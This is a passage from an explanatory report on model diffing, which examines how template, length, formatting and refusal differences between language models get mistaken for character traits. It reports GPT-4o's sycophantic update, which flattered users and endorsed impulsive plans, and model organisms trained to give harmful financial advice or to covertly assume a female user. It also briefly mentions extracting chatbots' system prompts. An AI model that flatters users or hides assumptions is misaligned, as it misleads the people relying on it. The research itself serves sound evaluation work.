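# How differences between language models get mistaken for differences in character

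## What a model diff compares and what counts as a character trait

A model diff is a systematic comparison of two language models that reports how their behaviour or internal activations differ. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) introduces the method by analogy with the "diff" tool that programmers have long used to list the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Researchers and developers use model diffs partly to claim that one model has a different character from another, for example that it is warmer, more candid or more cautious. A character trait is a tendency to act in a certain way that persists across topics, wordings and formats and predicts behaviour in new situations. A model's persona is the set of such traits it shows when it answers as an assistant. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, instead use "persona"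 for a set of specific details about a person, such as being a middle-aged grocery executive who bowls and likes spaghetti, and observe that AI researchers often confuse persona with personality.

The usual example of why character matters in model comparisons is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), pre-launch tests generally looked good, none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and some expert testers worried more about tone and style. A change in character was mistaken for a change in style, which is the reverse of the mistake this report is about. Anthropic suggests that a diff between the update and its predecessor might have flagged the problem,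 but this is conjecture because the company had not yet applied its tool to frontier models.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason for diffing. Fixed evaluations of what a model can do or how it tends to behave detect only what their designers thought to measure. Diffing instead compares two models to look for any differences between them.

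### From base model to instruct model

Developers make a chat assistant in two broad phases. In pre-training, they train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who must model the characters in a story to write the next line. A base model will continue a speech, a program or an argument on a web forum, and has no settled role as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the same model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer. The result is called an instruct model. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training an existing model on a smaller dataset.

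Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of this path for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then on long documents. To make the instruct version, they fine-tuned on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They also added examples of calling outside software tools and shaped the paired answers to encourage concise replies. A diff of the finished model against an earlier checkpoint would presumably show the brevity and tool use along with any change in character.

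Before an instruct model receives a conversation, software wraps it in a chat template, which adds special tokens and role labels to show where each message begins and who is speaking. In an example from Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, a user writes "Hello, how are you?", the assistant replies "I'm doing great. How can I help you today?", and the user writes again. Zephyr-7B receives all three messages as a single string, with a marker before each message to show whose turn it is and another after it to show where the text ends. To get an answer, the software adds one more marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, the model may go on writing the user's message.

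Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a pair of instruction marks around each user message and has no label for the assistant, so the two models receive the same conversation as different strings.

### Comparing answers and comparing activations

A researcher can diff two models by sending both the same prompts and looking for patterns in their answers. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. In one of their two pipelines, another language model reads each pair of answers and notes the differences. The software groups similar notes into clusters, and a language model condenses each cluster into one hypothesis of the form "Model A does X more than Model B", where A is the model that does X more according to most notes in the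 cluster. The method doesn't require access to the inside of either model, so it also works on commercial systems.

The other way is to compare activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations. They then use tools such as sparse autoencoders and crosscoders to break these down into latents, learned directions that are each meant to stand for one concept. A latent that matters in only one of the models is a candidate difference. To check whether it affects behaviour, researchers strengthen or suppress it while the model writes and see whether the answers change. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) defines model diffing in this narrower, internal sense, as the study of the changes that fine-tuning introduces inside a model.

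An answer-based diff misses differences that the prompts do not bring out. Kempf and colleagues tried both of their pipelines on a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Neither pipeline found the assumption, because it never showed in the model's answers to the WildChat prompts. An activation-based diff tends to return too much. Anthropic warns that one comparison can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter.

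### A working test for a trait

Philosophers and psychologists have debated a similar problem in people. The philosopher John Doris, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), says that a person has a global character trait only if they show it reliably over repeated trials of similar situations and also across situations that differ widely in how much they encourage it. Doris doubted that most people meet the second condition. In one experiment central to his case, 70 per cent of participants who were alone when they heard a woman cry out in the next room went to help, against 7 per cent of those who sat with a stranger who did nothing. Critics dispute how much such experiments prove about compassion, but an observer who had watched only the participants who were alone would have thought them very helpful. An examiner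 who tests a model under one template, with one set of phrasings, likewise sees its behaviour in only one kind of situation.

As a working test, a language model's tendency counts as a character trait if it persists when the topic, wording and format change, and if it predicts what the model does on prompts that weren't used to find it. It also shouldn't be explainable simply by what the model can do or what it is allowed to answer.

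A personality that shows up on a questionnaire may not persist through a long exchange. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, cites research in which personality measurements of language models shifted with paraphrase, question order and the conversation so far. Doris describes people as having local traits, which hold only in narrow situations. The same could be said of models, but the claim would have to name the situation.

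Kempf and colleagues offer a usable measure of how well a hypothesis about two models predicts their behaviour. They set aside 500 prompts and had an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares other models' answers) decide, for each hypothesis and each pair of answers, whether the behaviour appeared more in one model, more in the other, or in neither. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of pairs in which the behaviour appeared at all, and its accuracy is the share of those in which it appeared in the predicted model. One test case was a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour, in this case giving risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gives harmful advice reached 100 per cent accuracy at a frequency of 3.4 per cent, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. The low frequency need not count against a trait, because few everyday prompts give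 a model the chance to offer harmful financial advice. But accurate prediction alone does not show that a difference is one of character. A newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the older one, and that difference also appeared on the unseen prompts. A manner of writing can belong to character, but a habit of using tables is hardly a trait like candour or caution.

That leaves ability and permission. Researchers on measurement call a tendency a propensity and set it against a capability: what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into a formula. More capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, whereas a tendency can be too weak for the task or too strong. They place a model at a point θ on a scale for the tendency and give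 each task a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the probability of success is

σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply success falls away at the limits. If U is infinite, the second factor becomes 1 and what remains is the standard formula for ability. Their example is a model with a bias towards red that has to pick the pot with more money in it. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue, a slight bias is enough to spoil the choice. With $200 in the blue pot, only a strong bias will.

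The choice of pot is evidence of bias only if the model can compare two sums of money. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore wrote deliberately easy questions, and they fault many existing tests for mixing tendency with ability or with refusal. The propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, but they had induced those propensities on purpose, so the result supports their measuring method more than any claim about how two released models differ. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) adds the simple safeguard of reporting a trait score together with the share of valid answers, because the score can change when only a small fraction of the answers is still usable.

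### What else goes into a measured difference

As a first approximation, the measured difference between two models is a sum:

measured difference ≈ trait difference + template + format and length + refusals + capability + data quirks

Every term after the trait difference is a confound, meaning another difference between the compared models or conditions that produces the same measured difference.

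- The template contributes when two models receive the same words in different wrapping, or when one receives no wrapping. Someone asks two models what it feels like to be a chatbot. The wrapped one replies that it is only a program, the bare one muses about its feelings, and the reader credits the second with openness. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found a shift of this kind within the same instruct models when he took the template away.
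- Format and length cover layout and sheer quantity of text. Two models give the same advice about wine on a carpet, one in two sentences and the other under headings with a table, and the second seems colder, or perhaps more conscientious. Tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of answers from the older Gemini version that Kempf and colleagues examined, and in 13.9 per cent from the newer.
- Refusals differ in how often they occur and in how they sound. Two models decline to write out the lyrics of a hit song, one with an apology and one without, and the apology passes for warmth. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the rate of apology or regret in refusals was 14 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 61 per cent for Qwen3-32B, two sizes of one model family.
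- Capability is what a model is able to do. A model that misreads a railway timetable and confidently gives the wrong departure looks careless, or even dishonest, next to one that reads it correctly.
- Data quirks are accidental patterns in the training text that resurface in answers. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A reader may hear fellow feeling in that. Marks and colleagues put it down to the many human characters in the pre-training text.

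The sum is only approximate because its parts can interact. Suppose two models each give warm answers to 20 per cent of prompts in plain text, but inside the chat template one does so for 40 per cent and the other for 70 per cent. Adding a fixed amount for the trait to a fixed amount for the template can't produce a difference of zero in plain text and 30 points in the template. Training has given the second model a tendency that appears only in the template.

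*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) concludes that training installs a policy for how models describe themselves, and that the chat format acts as a gate on that policy. Without the format, post-trained models still referred to themselves as an AI in the first person three to four times as often as the base model did, but another part of the trained pattern appeared only with the format.

### Claims about the product and claims about the weights

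Whether something is a confound depends on the question. People who use a chatbot always use its weights (the numbers that training sets) together with a template, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation), sampling settings and sometimes a memory of earlier chats. A claim about that deployed product includes the template, so a test without it would describe something that hardly anyone uses. But if the claim is about what training did to the weights, a template that differs between the two models is a confound.

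OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o shows that a product's behavior can change while the underlying model stays the same. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the damage. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A diff of ChatGPT from just before and just after the prompt change should have found less sycophancy, and that would have been correct about the product. But it would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI had retrained the model, because the weights had not changed.

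One way to separate the effect of a model's weights from the effect of its output's form is to keep the weights fixed and vary the form. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) ran three versions of Olmo 3 that normally write out their reasoning before they answer, then ran them again with an empty reasoning section already inserted. Since the weights are identical, any change between the two runs comes from the form of the output.

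Comparing different weights on the same input is harder. If Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct each get their own template, the text around the prompt differs. If they share one, at least one of them gets input unlike what its developers trained it on. Giving both models plain text does not solve the problem either, so *Who Put the I in AI?* treats its plain-text control as a bound on the effect of the format rather than a clean measurement of the effect of training.

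What a refusal means also depends on the question being asked. A model's refusal to discuss doses is important product information for a pharmacist choosing an assistant, but a researcher comparing how candid two models are has only a missing answer.

Even a difference that is clearly in the weights could have arisen in more than one way. Anthropic's tool isolated a feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had no counterpart in the Chinese model it was compared with. Amplifying this feature turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority. The method cannot determine whether Meta's developers added the feature on purpose or whether it came in unnoticed with the training data.

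## Experiments that switch the chat template on and off

Every stage of post-training uses examples formatted with a chat template, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so some of an instruct model's learned behaviour may depend on that format. Researchers can test this on open models, where they can remove the template without changing the weights.

### How models describe themselves

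Maczan ran this test on the way models talk about themselves. He tested eight pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, in three conditions: the base model on plain text, the instruct model on plain text, and the instruct model inside its template. Of the 40 prompts he wrote, ten invited the model to describe itself, ten were odd requests such as explaining itself to an alien species, ten let it write anything, and ten were factual controls, such as how a combustion engine works. He collected ten answers to each prompt from each pair in each condition, for a total of 9,600.

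Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, marked whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") and whether it claimed felt experience ("I feel", "I find joy in"). It also rated how strongly the answer referred to the model itself, from 0 to 2. Maczan then labelled 87 answers by hand. He agreed with the judge on every disclaimer and closely on self-reference, with a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. He gives no agreement figure for claims of experience, which are presumably harder to judge than a stock phrase.

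These are the averages over the eight models on the prompts that invited self-description:

| | Base, plain text | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers claiming felt experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Strength of self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

The middle condition has the same format as the base model and the same weights as the templated model, so it splits the overall difference into two steps. If Y is the rate for a given set of weights and a given format, then

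Y(instruct, template) − Y(base, plain) = [Y(instruct, plain) − Y(base, plain)] + [Y(instruct, template) − Y(instruct, plain)]

The change of weights adds 24 percentage points to the rate of disclaimers and the template adds 17, for a total rise of 41. For claims of experience, the change of weights adds 9.5 points and the template subtracts 14, for a net fall of 4.5. On plain text, the instruct models claimed experience almost three times as often as their base versions, but the template removed nearly all of those claims. A researcher who compared only the base model on plain text with the chat model in its template would miss that increase, see only the small net fall, and might conclude that post-training makes models a little more reticent about feelings.

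When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B denied having feelings if the prompt used the chat template, but wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" if it didn't. The second answer may not be in the assistant's voice, because a question with no marked assistant turn could just as well be the start of a poem or a story.

The template's share of the rise in self-reference also depends on the prompt. On the odd requests, self-reference rose from 0.37 in the base models to 0.61 in the instruct models on plain text, and to 1.58 when the template was added, so the template accounts for 80 per cent of the rise. On direct questions about the model, it accounts for 53 per cent. On the factual controls, all three conditions scored close to zero.

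### The missing fourth condition

Two sets of weights and two formats make four combinations, and Maczan ran three. He did not put the base models in a template, so his data cannot show the interaction, which is how much the template's effect depends on the weights:

interaction = [Y(instruct, template) − Y(instruct, plain)] − [Y(base, template) − Y(base, plain)]

If the base models had disclaimed in 12 per cent of answers inside the template, the same rate as on plain text, the template would have had no effect on its own. Its 17-point effect in the post-trained models would then have come entirely from a link between the format and the disclaimer that they learned in post-training. If the base models had disclaimed in 29 per cent of answers inside the template, it would have added 17 points to both kinds of model, and the interaction would have been zero. Base models could reach that rate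 if their pre-training text already contained many dialogues in which an AI makes such disclaimers.

The gap also limits what one can say about whether post-training raises or lowers claims of experience. On plain text, it raises them by 9.5 points. Inside the template, its effect is 1 per cent minus whatever the base models would have scored there. Unless they would have scored below 1 per cent, post-training does not raise such claims inside the template, and probably lowers them. The ordinary base-versus-chat comparison therefore gets the direction of the effect wrong for plain text, but may well get it right for conversations.

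In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ran all four combinations of model and template to test which models better predict what people do in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. They used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and 10,050 human decisions. They gave each model the game so far and an unfinished line of structured text, then compared the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". For the fourth combination, they gave each base model the chat template of its post-trained partner.

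When each model received its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of nearly ten to one. The ratio was 5.0 to one when both received plain text and 5.3 to one when both received the template. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the base models' advantage comes from the weights. That seems right, since the ratio is similar whichever format the models share. But it is about twice as large when the formats differ, so the mismatch may have exaggerated the advantage, unless the increase comes from which pairs passed the study's filters each time.

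They attribute the advantage to post-training shifting a model's predictions towards how people ought to play. On one-shot games, where people stay closer to textbook play, the post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons. This explanation concerns the models' tendencies rather than their ability, and testing the four combinations makes it much harder to dismiss as an effect of formatting.

Their method also suits base models unusually well, because it needs only one word from them. When the team replaced the structured line with looser wording, the probability that the base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent, and the comparison became useless. Anyone who tests the condition missing from Maczan's experiment will face a harder version of this problem, because a base model given unfamiliar markers may write few disclaimers only because it writes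 nonsense.

### Adding the disclaimer back by hand

Maczan also looked for the disclaimer in the activations of three of the instruct models. At a middle layer, he took the average activation when the model was disclaiming and subtracted the average when it was not. He then added the resulting direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, at every token the model wrote. The table shows the share of answers with a disclaimer.

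| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Without a template, adding the direction raised every model to its templated rate or above it. This fits the idea that the template works partly through the same direction, but the close match is partly due to the strength Maczan chose. He tried several strengths and kept the one with the largest effect among those that left under 1 per cent of answers broken. At half that strength, adding the direction to the templated models raised the rate by only about one point, and at one and a half times, 15 per cent of answers were broken.

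As a control, Maczan added a random direction of the same length. This made little difference in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered disclaimers in Qwen by 25 points. Subtracting the real direction from Qwen lowered them by only 10, so that drop is no evidence that he found anything specific to disclaimers in that model. Adding the real direction raised disclaimers by 30 points, which is better evidence because adding the random one lowered them. Maczan has no explanation for Qwen's reaction and lists it as a limitation. Repeating the control with many random directions would show whether this result was a fluke.

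When Maczan subtracted the disclaimer direction, claims of experience changed little. The directions for disclaimers and claims of experience had a cosine similarity of between 0.17 and 0.44, whereas exact opposites would have −1. So a model that disclaims less than another does not necessarily claim more experience, and a diff should score disclaimers and claims separately.

The study has one author, one judge and ten handwritten prompts of each kind. Its models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the assistants most people use now. Larger models show related effects, though not from switching a template. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the role of an engineer and asked whether it was a large language model. It answered that it was both a language model and an engineer. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant persona, it answered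 that it was not a language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on prompts in a human-and-assistant format. Forcing this latent strongly negative made the model answer more like a human.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) cites separate evidence for the part that lies in the weights. In work by Kim and colleagues on three open models, safety fine-tuning made the models attribute less consciousness to themselves and to other beings.

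### Which part of the template does the work

Removing a template changes several things at once. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompts for five instruct models. The one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct contains a system prompt with the model's name, its maker and the statement that it is a helpful assistant. The prompts for Llama, Tulu, Mistral and Phi contain nothing like this. Three of Maczan's eight models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, so if he used the default template, their disclaimers may partly reflect this system prompt.

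Yun and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to the same request varied under four prompt formats: the full chat template, a fake template with the same layout but meaningless markers, only the plain words "user" and "assistant" around the instruction, and the bare instruction. Swapping the real markers for meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. With just the plain role words, the answers still varied much less than with the bare instruction. The dialogue layout seems to narrow the answers more than any particular special token does, so a researcher who removes the special tokens but leaves "user:" and "assistant:" in place has not really switched the template off.

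Across five models and nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more varied answers than the full template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one set of story completions, the average distance between answers was 0.19 with the full template and 0.38 with the bare instruction. On creative-writing prompts, asking a smaller Llama model to be creative inside the template raised the score only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare instruction.

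The team also fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model on the same kind of instruction data with no chat formatting, and its answers stayed about as varied as those from bare instructions. This suggests that the narrowing comes from what a model learns to associate with the format, not from the instruction data alone. However, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) consistently gave higher scores to the templated answers to general questions, so some of the extra variety probably comes from worse answers.

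Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found a similar spread across models. They asked each of fourteen models 50 times for a metaphor about time. With chat templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also offered mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows, and the answers were further apart when plotted by meaning. The experiment used only one prompt and no numerical measure, so it illustrates the effect more than it establishes its size.

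In their main experiment, Kwon and Zou gave sixteen models openings with almost no content, such as "Actually,", without a chat template. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of cases, while the Llama models' most common subject was literature, at 9.1 per cent. Inside a template, models given such an opening often just asked what the user wanted, so a template can hide a difference between models as well as create one.

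Calling the Llama models literary by character would still be a stretch, because their preferences changed with the style of the opening and did not reliably match what the models were good at. Without a template, models also sometimes repeated themselves endlessly, in 1.9 per cent of DeepSeek's outputs and 10.3 per cent of Qwen's. Unless researchers remove such text, a plain-text diff will partly compare these failures.

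### A preference that survives without the template

Some tendencies depend on the template much less than disclaimers do. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to request a harmless or a harmful task. Each message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails equal probability.

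The test covered 100 pairs of tasks. Nguyen swapped the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a bias towards the word "heads" would cancel out. Base models gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability. Across six instruct models from three families, the average probability of the harmless outcome ranged from about 54 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B to 83 per cent in Qwen 2.5 14B. Another model, Gemma 3 4B, leaned slightly towards the harmful outcome, and Nguyen could not explain why.

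Nguyen ran the instruct models both on plain text and inside their templates. The template did not consistently strengthen the preference, so Nguyen concludes that its special tokens are not the cause. That makes the preference a better candidate for a character trait than the disclaimer. But the example prompt in the study opens with the word "Human:". Even without the template, this may have signalled a chat, given Yun and colleagues' findings about plain role words.

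Nguyen used models from the Allen Institute for AI to follow the preference through training. In the 32-billion-parameter instruct model, it appeared when the developers trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage of reinforcement learning then increased it inside the chat template but left it unchanged on plain text. Comparing the model before and after that stage would therefore reveal the change only if the test used the template.

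### Moving the role label

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, kept the template and changed only the role it assigned to a message. They presented the same text as the assistant's, the user's or the system's, and asked the model who wrote it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the model itself, with a probability of 0.77 when the label was "assistant" and at most 0.07 when it was "user" or "system". The answer followed the label, so the model could name itself as the author of text it had not written.

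Only seven of the 25 models recognised their own messages in this way, so the effect of changing the label varies widely between models. In the six models that the team examined more closely, the label did not disturb unrelated answers. These models still correctly gave the last number in the message, or the product of two numbers, at least 93 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also included a control that would be useful in other template studies. They changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the message and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the models that recognised their own messages, the median effect of changing the word was 8 per cent of the effect of switching the label between user and assistant. In the twelve models that showed no sign of marking or recognising their own messages, it was 81 per cent, so switching the label had little more effect than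 changing an ordinary word. Maczan has no comparable figure for how much an irrelevant change to the prompt would affect his disclaimer rates.

### Why closed models rarely allow the test

Maczan varied the format while keeping the weights, prompts and sampling settings the same, so the format caused the 17-point rise in disclaimers in the models he tested. Plain text is also a format, so the answers a model gives in it aren't necessarily its real opinion of itself.

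Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on a commercial model. They usually send a list of messages, and the provider adds the template on its own servers. They also have no base version to compare with, which is why Shapira and colleagues used only open models. Kwon and Zou avoided commercial services because these might add hidden system prompts or alter the output.

Outsiders can usually change the system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used it to give models a false identity, for example by telling one that it was Gemini Flash, trained by Google. Its researchers also got the chat services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to reveal their standing instructions, and all three sets of instructions gave the model cues to its identity in the first two lines. Anyone who compares these services' answers about themselves is therefore partly comparing those lines.

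The companies have the base models and control the template. Nguyen's coin-toss test comes from Marks and colleagues, who ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its unreleased base model. Nguyen could repeat the test only on open models.

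## Comparing written answers: length, formatting and the side effects of fine-tuning

Outsiders cannot remove the chat template from a commercial model, but they can send it prompts and read the answers, so most comparisons of released models rely on written answers. Someone who reads these answers for signs of character is also responding to their length, their layout and any damage from the last round of training.

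### From pairs of answers to a tested hypothesis

The first of Kempf and colleagues' two pipelines turns a language model's notes on pairs of answers into hypotheses. In full, it has six steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 WildChat prompts, once each and in at most 1,024 tokens.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
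3. The software replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in these notes with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as notes on one subject. It then converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and groups the neighbours.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash condenses each group into one hypothesis that a judge can test on new answers.
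5. The software assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the notes named. If that model's share is below 65 per cent, it drops the group.
6. An LLM judge checks each hypothesis against the original answers, to weed out those that the data don't support, and then against the 500 unseen prompts.

The 65 per cent rule removes noise, but it can also remove a difference that depends on the situation. If a model is wordier than its rival about code but terser in conversation, it would be described as wordier in some notes and terser in others, and the judge might never see the difference.

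In the second pipeline, a third model (Llama 3.3 70B) reads both sets of answers, and a sparse autoencoder records which latents are active as it reads. The latents whose frequency differs most between the two sets become hypotheses. The method uses only the third model's activations, not those of the models under comparison, so it also works on commercial systems. Kempf and colleagues gave the third model each prompt along with its answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

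The first pipeline follows VibeCheck (Dunlap and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding "vibes" that distinguish two models' answers and checking whether those vibes predict which model wrote an answer. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, criticize VibeCheck for not aligning the prompts behind the answers and for lacking rigorous statistical tests.

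### Frequency and accuracy

The judge doesn't know which model a hypothesis favours, and the software shuffles the order of the two answers. Let J = 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, J = −1 if it picks the other model, and J = 0 if it picks neither. Over n pairs of answers,

frequency = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

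Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent. The judge may pick neither model, either because the behaviour is absent or because both answers show it equally. A trait that two models show equally can therefore have a measured frequency near zero, even if it appears often.

An earlier method ranked hypotheses by a single score, which in these terms comes to

combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

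Kempf and colleagues object that this score mixes up how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right when it does. A hypothesis that applies to 10 per cent of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, but so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

The hypothesis that a fine-tuned Qwen model gives harmful advice shows why accuracy and frequency both matter. It was 100 per cent accurate but applied to only 3.4 per cent of pairs, so its combined score was 0.034, compared with 0.73 for the hypothesis that the same model writes shorter answers. Sorting by combined score or by frequency would put the harmful advice far below the brevity. Accuracy alone has the opposite weakness, because a hypothesis that applied to only two pairs and was correct for both would also reach 100 per cent. The harmful advice hypothesis applied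 to 17 pairs, and guessing would get all 17 right about once in 130,000 attempts. Still, 17 pairs is a small sample, and a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would also be correct for all of them about 2 per cent of the time.

The table gives some of the hypotheses from the first pipeline for all three pairs of models.

| Pair of models | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
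|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The newer version uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 |
| | The newer version uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 0.35 |
| | The older version prefers continuous, narrative-driven presentation | 84.6% | 15.6% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained on risky financial advice | The trained version gives harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
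| | Its answers are shorter | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| | It states false or invented things | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume a female user | The trained version's answers are shorter | 97.3% | 83.0% | 0.79 |
| | It repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% | 0.12 |
| | It invents details | 72.0% | 26.5% | 0.12 |

### Two versions of Gemini

The Gemini comparison, between a stable model and a September 2025 preview of its successor, is the closest of the three to what an ordinary user would want. Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of the differences by counting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

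The two pipelines described the tables differently. According to the sparse-autoencoder pipeline, the newer version used more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. The other pipeline's hypothesis was that this version used tables to present organised information. Three language models rated how abstract each description was on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the first 1.33 and the second 3.0.

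The phrase for the older version, "narrative-driven", scored 4.33. It suggests a model that likes telling stories, but "makes fewer tables" might describe many of the same answers. The narrative hypothesis applied to 15.6 per cent of pairs and the table hypothesis to 11.4 per cent, so the two could rest largely on the same pairs, although Kempf and colleagues do not report the overlap. They also describe the older version's tone as conversational. That may be a real and separate difference, but they published counts for tables and equations and none for tone.

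The Gemini hypotheses were also less reliable as a group. Average accuracy was above 87 per cent for both pipelines on the two fine-tuned models, but on Gemini it was 63.4 per cent for the first pipeline and 72.3 per cent for the second. Differences between two releases of a commercial model are subtler than those that deliberate fine-tuning produces, and a judge more often picks the wrong version.

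Kempf and colleagues also tried a third method. They looked for the points in an answer where the two versions' predictions for the next token differed most, relative to how uncertain each prediction was, and had both versions continue from there. A language model then proposed hypotheses about how the continuations differed. Nearly all the differences the method found were in formatting. Asked for an anniversary message, the newer version opened its list of options with a Markdown heading in all 20 continuations, while the older version used bold type in all 20. Elsewhere, the versions differed in whether they put one dollar sign or two around an equation. The method's score favours places where each model's prediction is nearly certain, which makes it well suited to finding formatting marks. It would probably miss a difference in attitude that shifts many word choices slightly.

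### A model trained to give bad financial advice

The pipelines' clearest success was with Qwen 2.5 7B. Both found that the version trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though the WildChat prompts cover all kinds of subjects. Both also found many other differences. Only the first pipeline reported that the trained version's answers were much shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens against 495.8 for the original.

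The sparse-autoencoder pipeline produced the hypothesis that the advice was counter-intuitive or harmful and "often presented as a simplified or overly confident solution", with an accuracy of 96.5 per cent and a frequency of 17.2 per cent. Overconfidence, which sounds like a character trait, is hard to separate from brevity. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a single company. An answer of 500 tokens has room for a recommendation, the main risks and a suggestion to see an adviser, while an answer of 68 tokens may have room only for the recommendation. The short answer will look more confident even if the training did not change the model's disposition to express doubt.

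Brevity cannot explain the harmful advice, because sound advice such as "spread your money across many companies" is also short. A fair test of overconfidence would compare the model with one trained on equally short but sound advice. If that second model also seemed overconfident, the length of its answers would be the likely cause.

The wording of a hypothesis also affects how much attention it gets. Kempf and colleagues had language models rate how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. The plain statement that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice scored 2.67 out of 5, while the version about simplified and overconfident solutions scored 4.33. The researchers suspect that the framing caused the difference. A tool that showed the most interesting hypotheses first would therefore favour descriptions that are more about the model's manner, including those harder to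 support.

### A model trained to assume that its user is a woman

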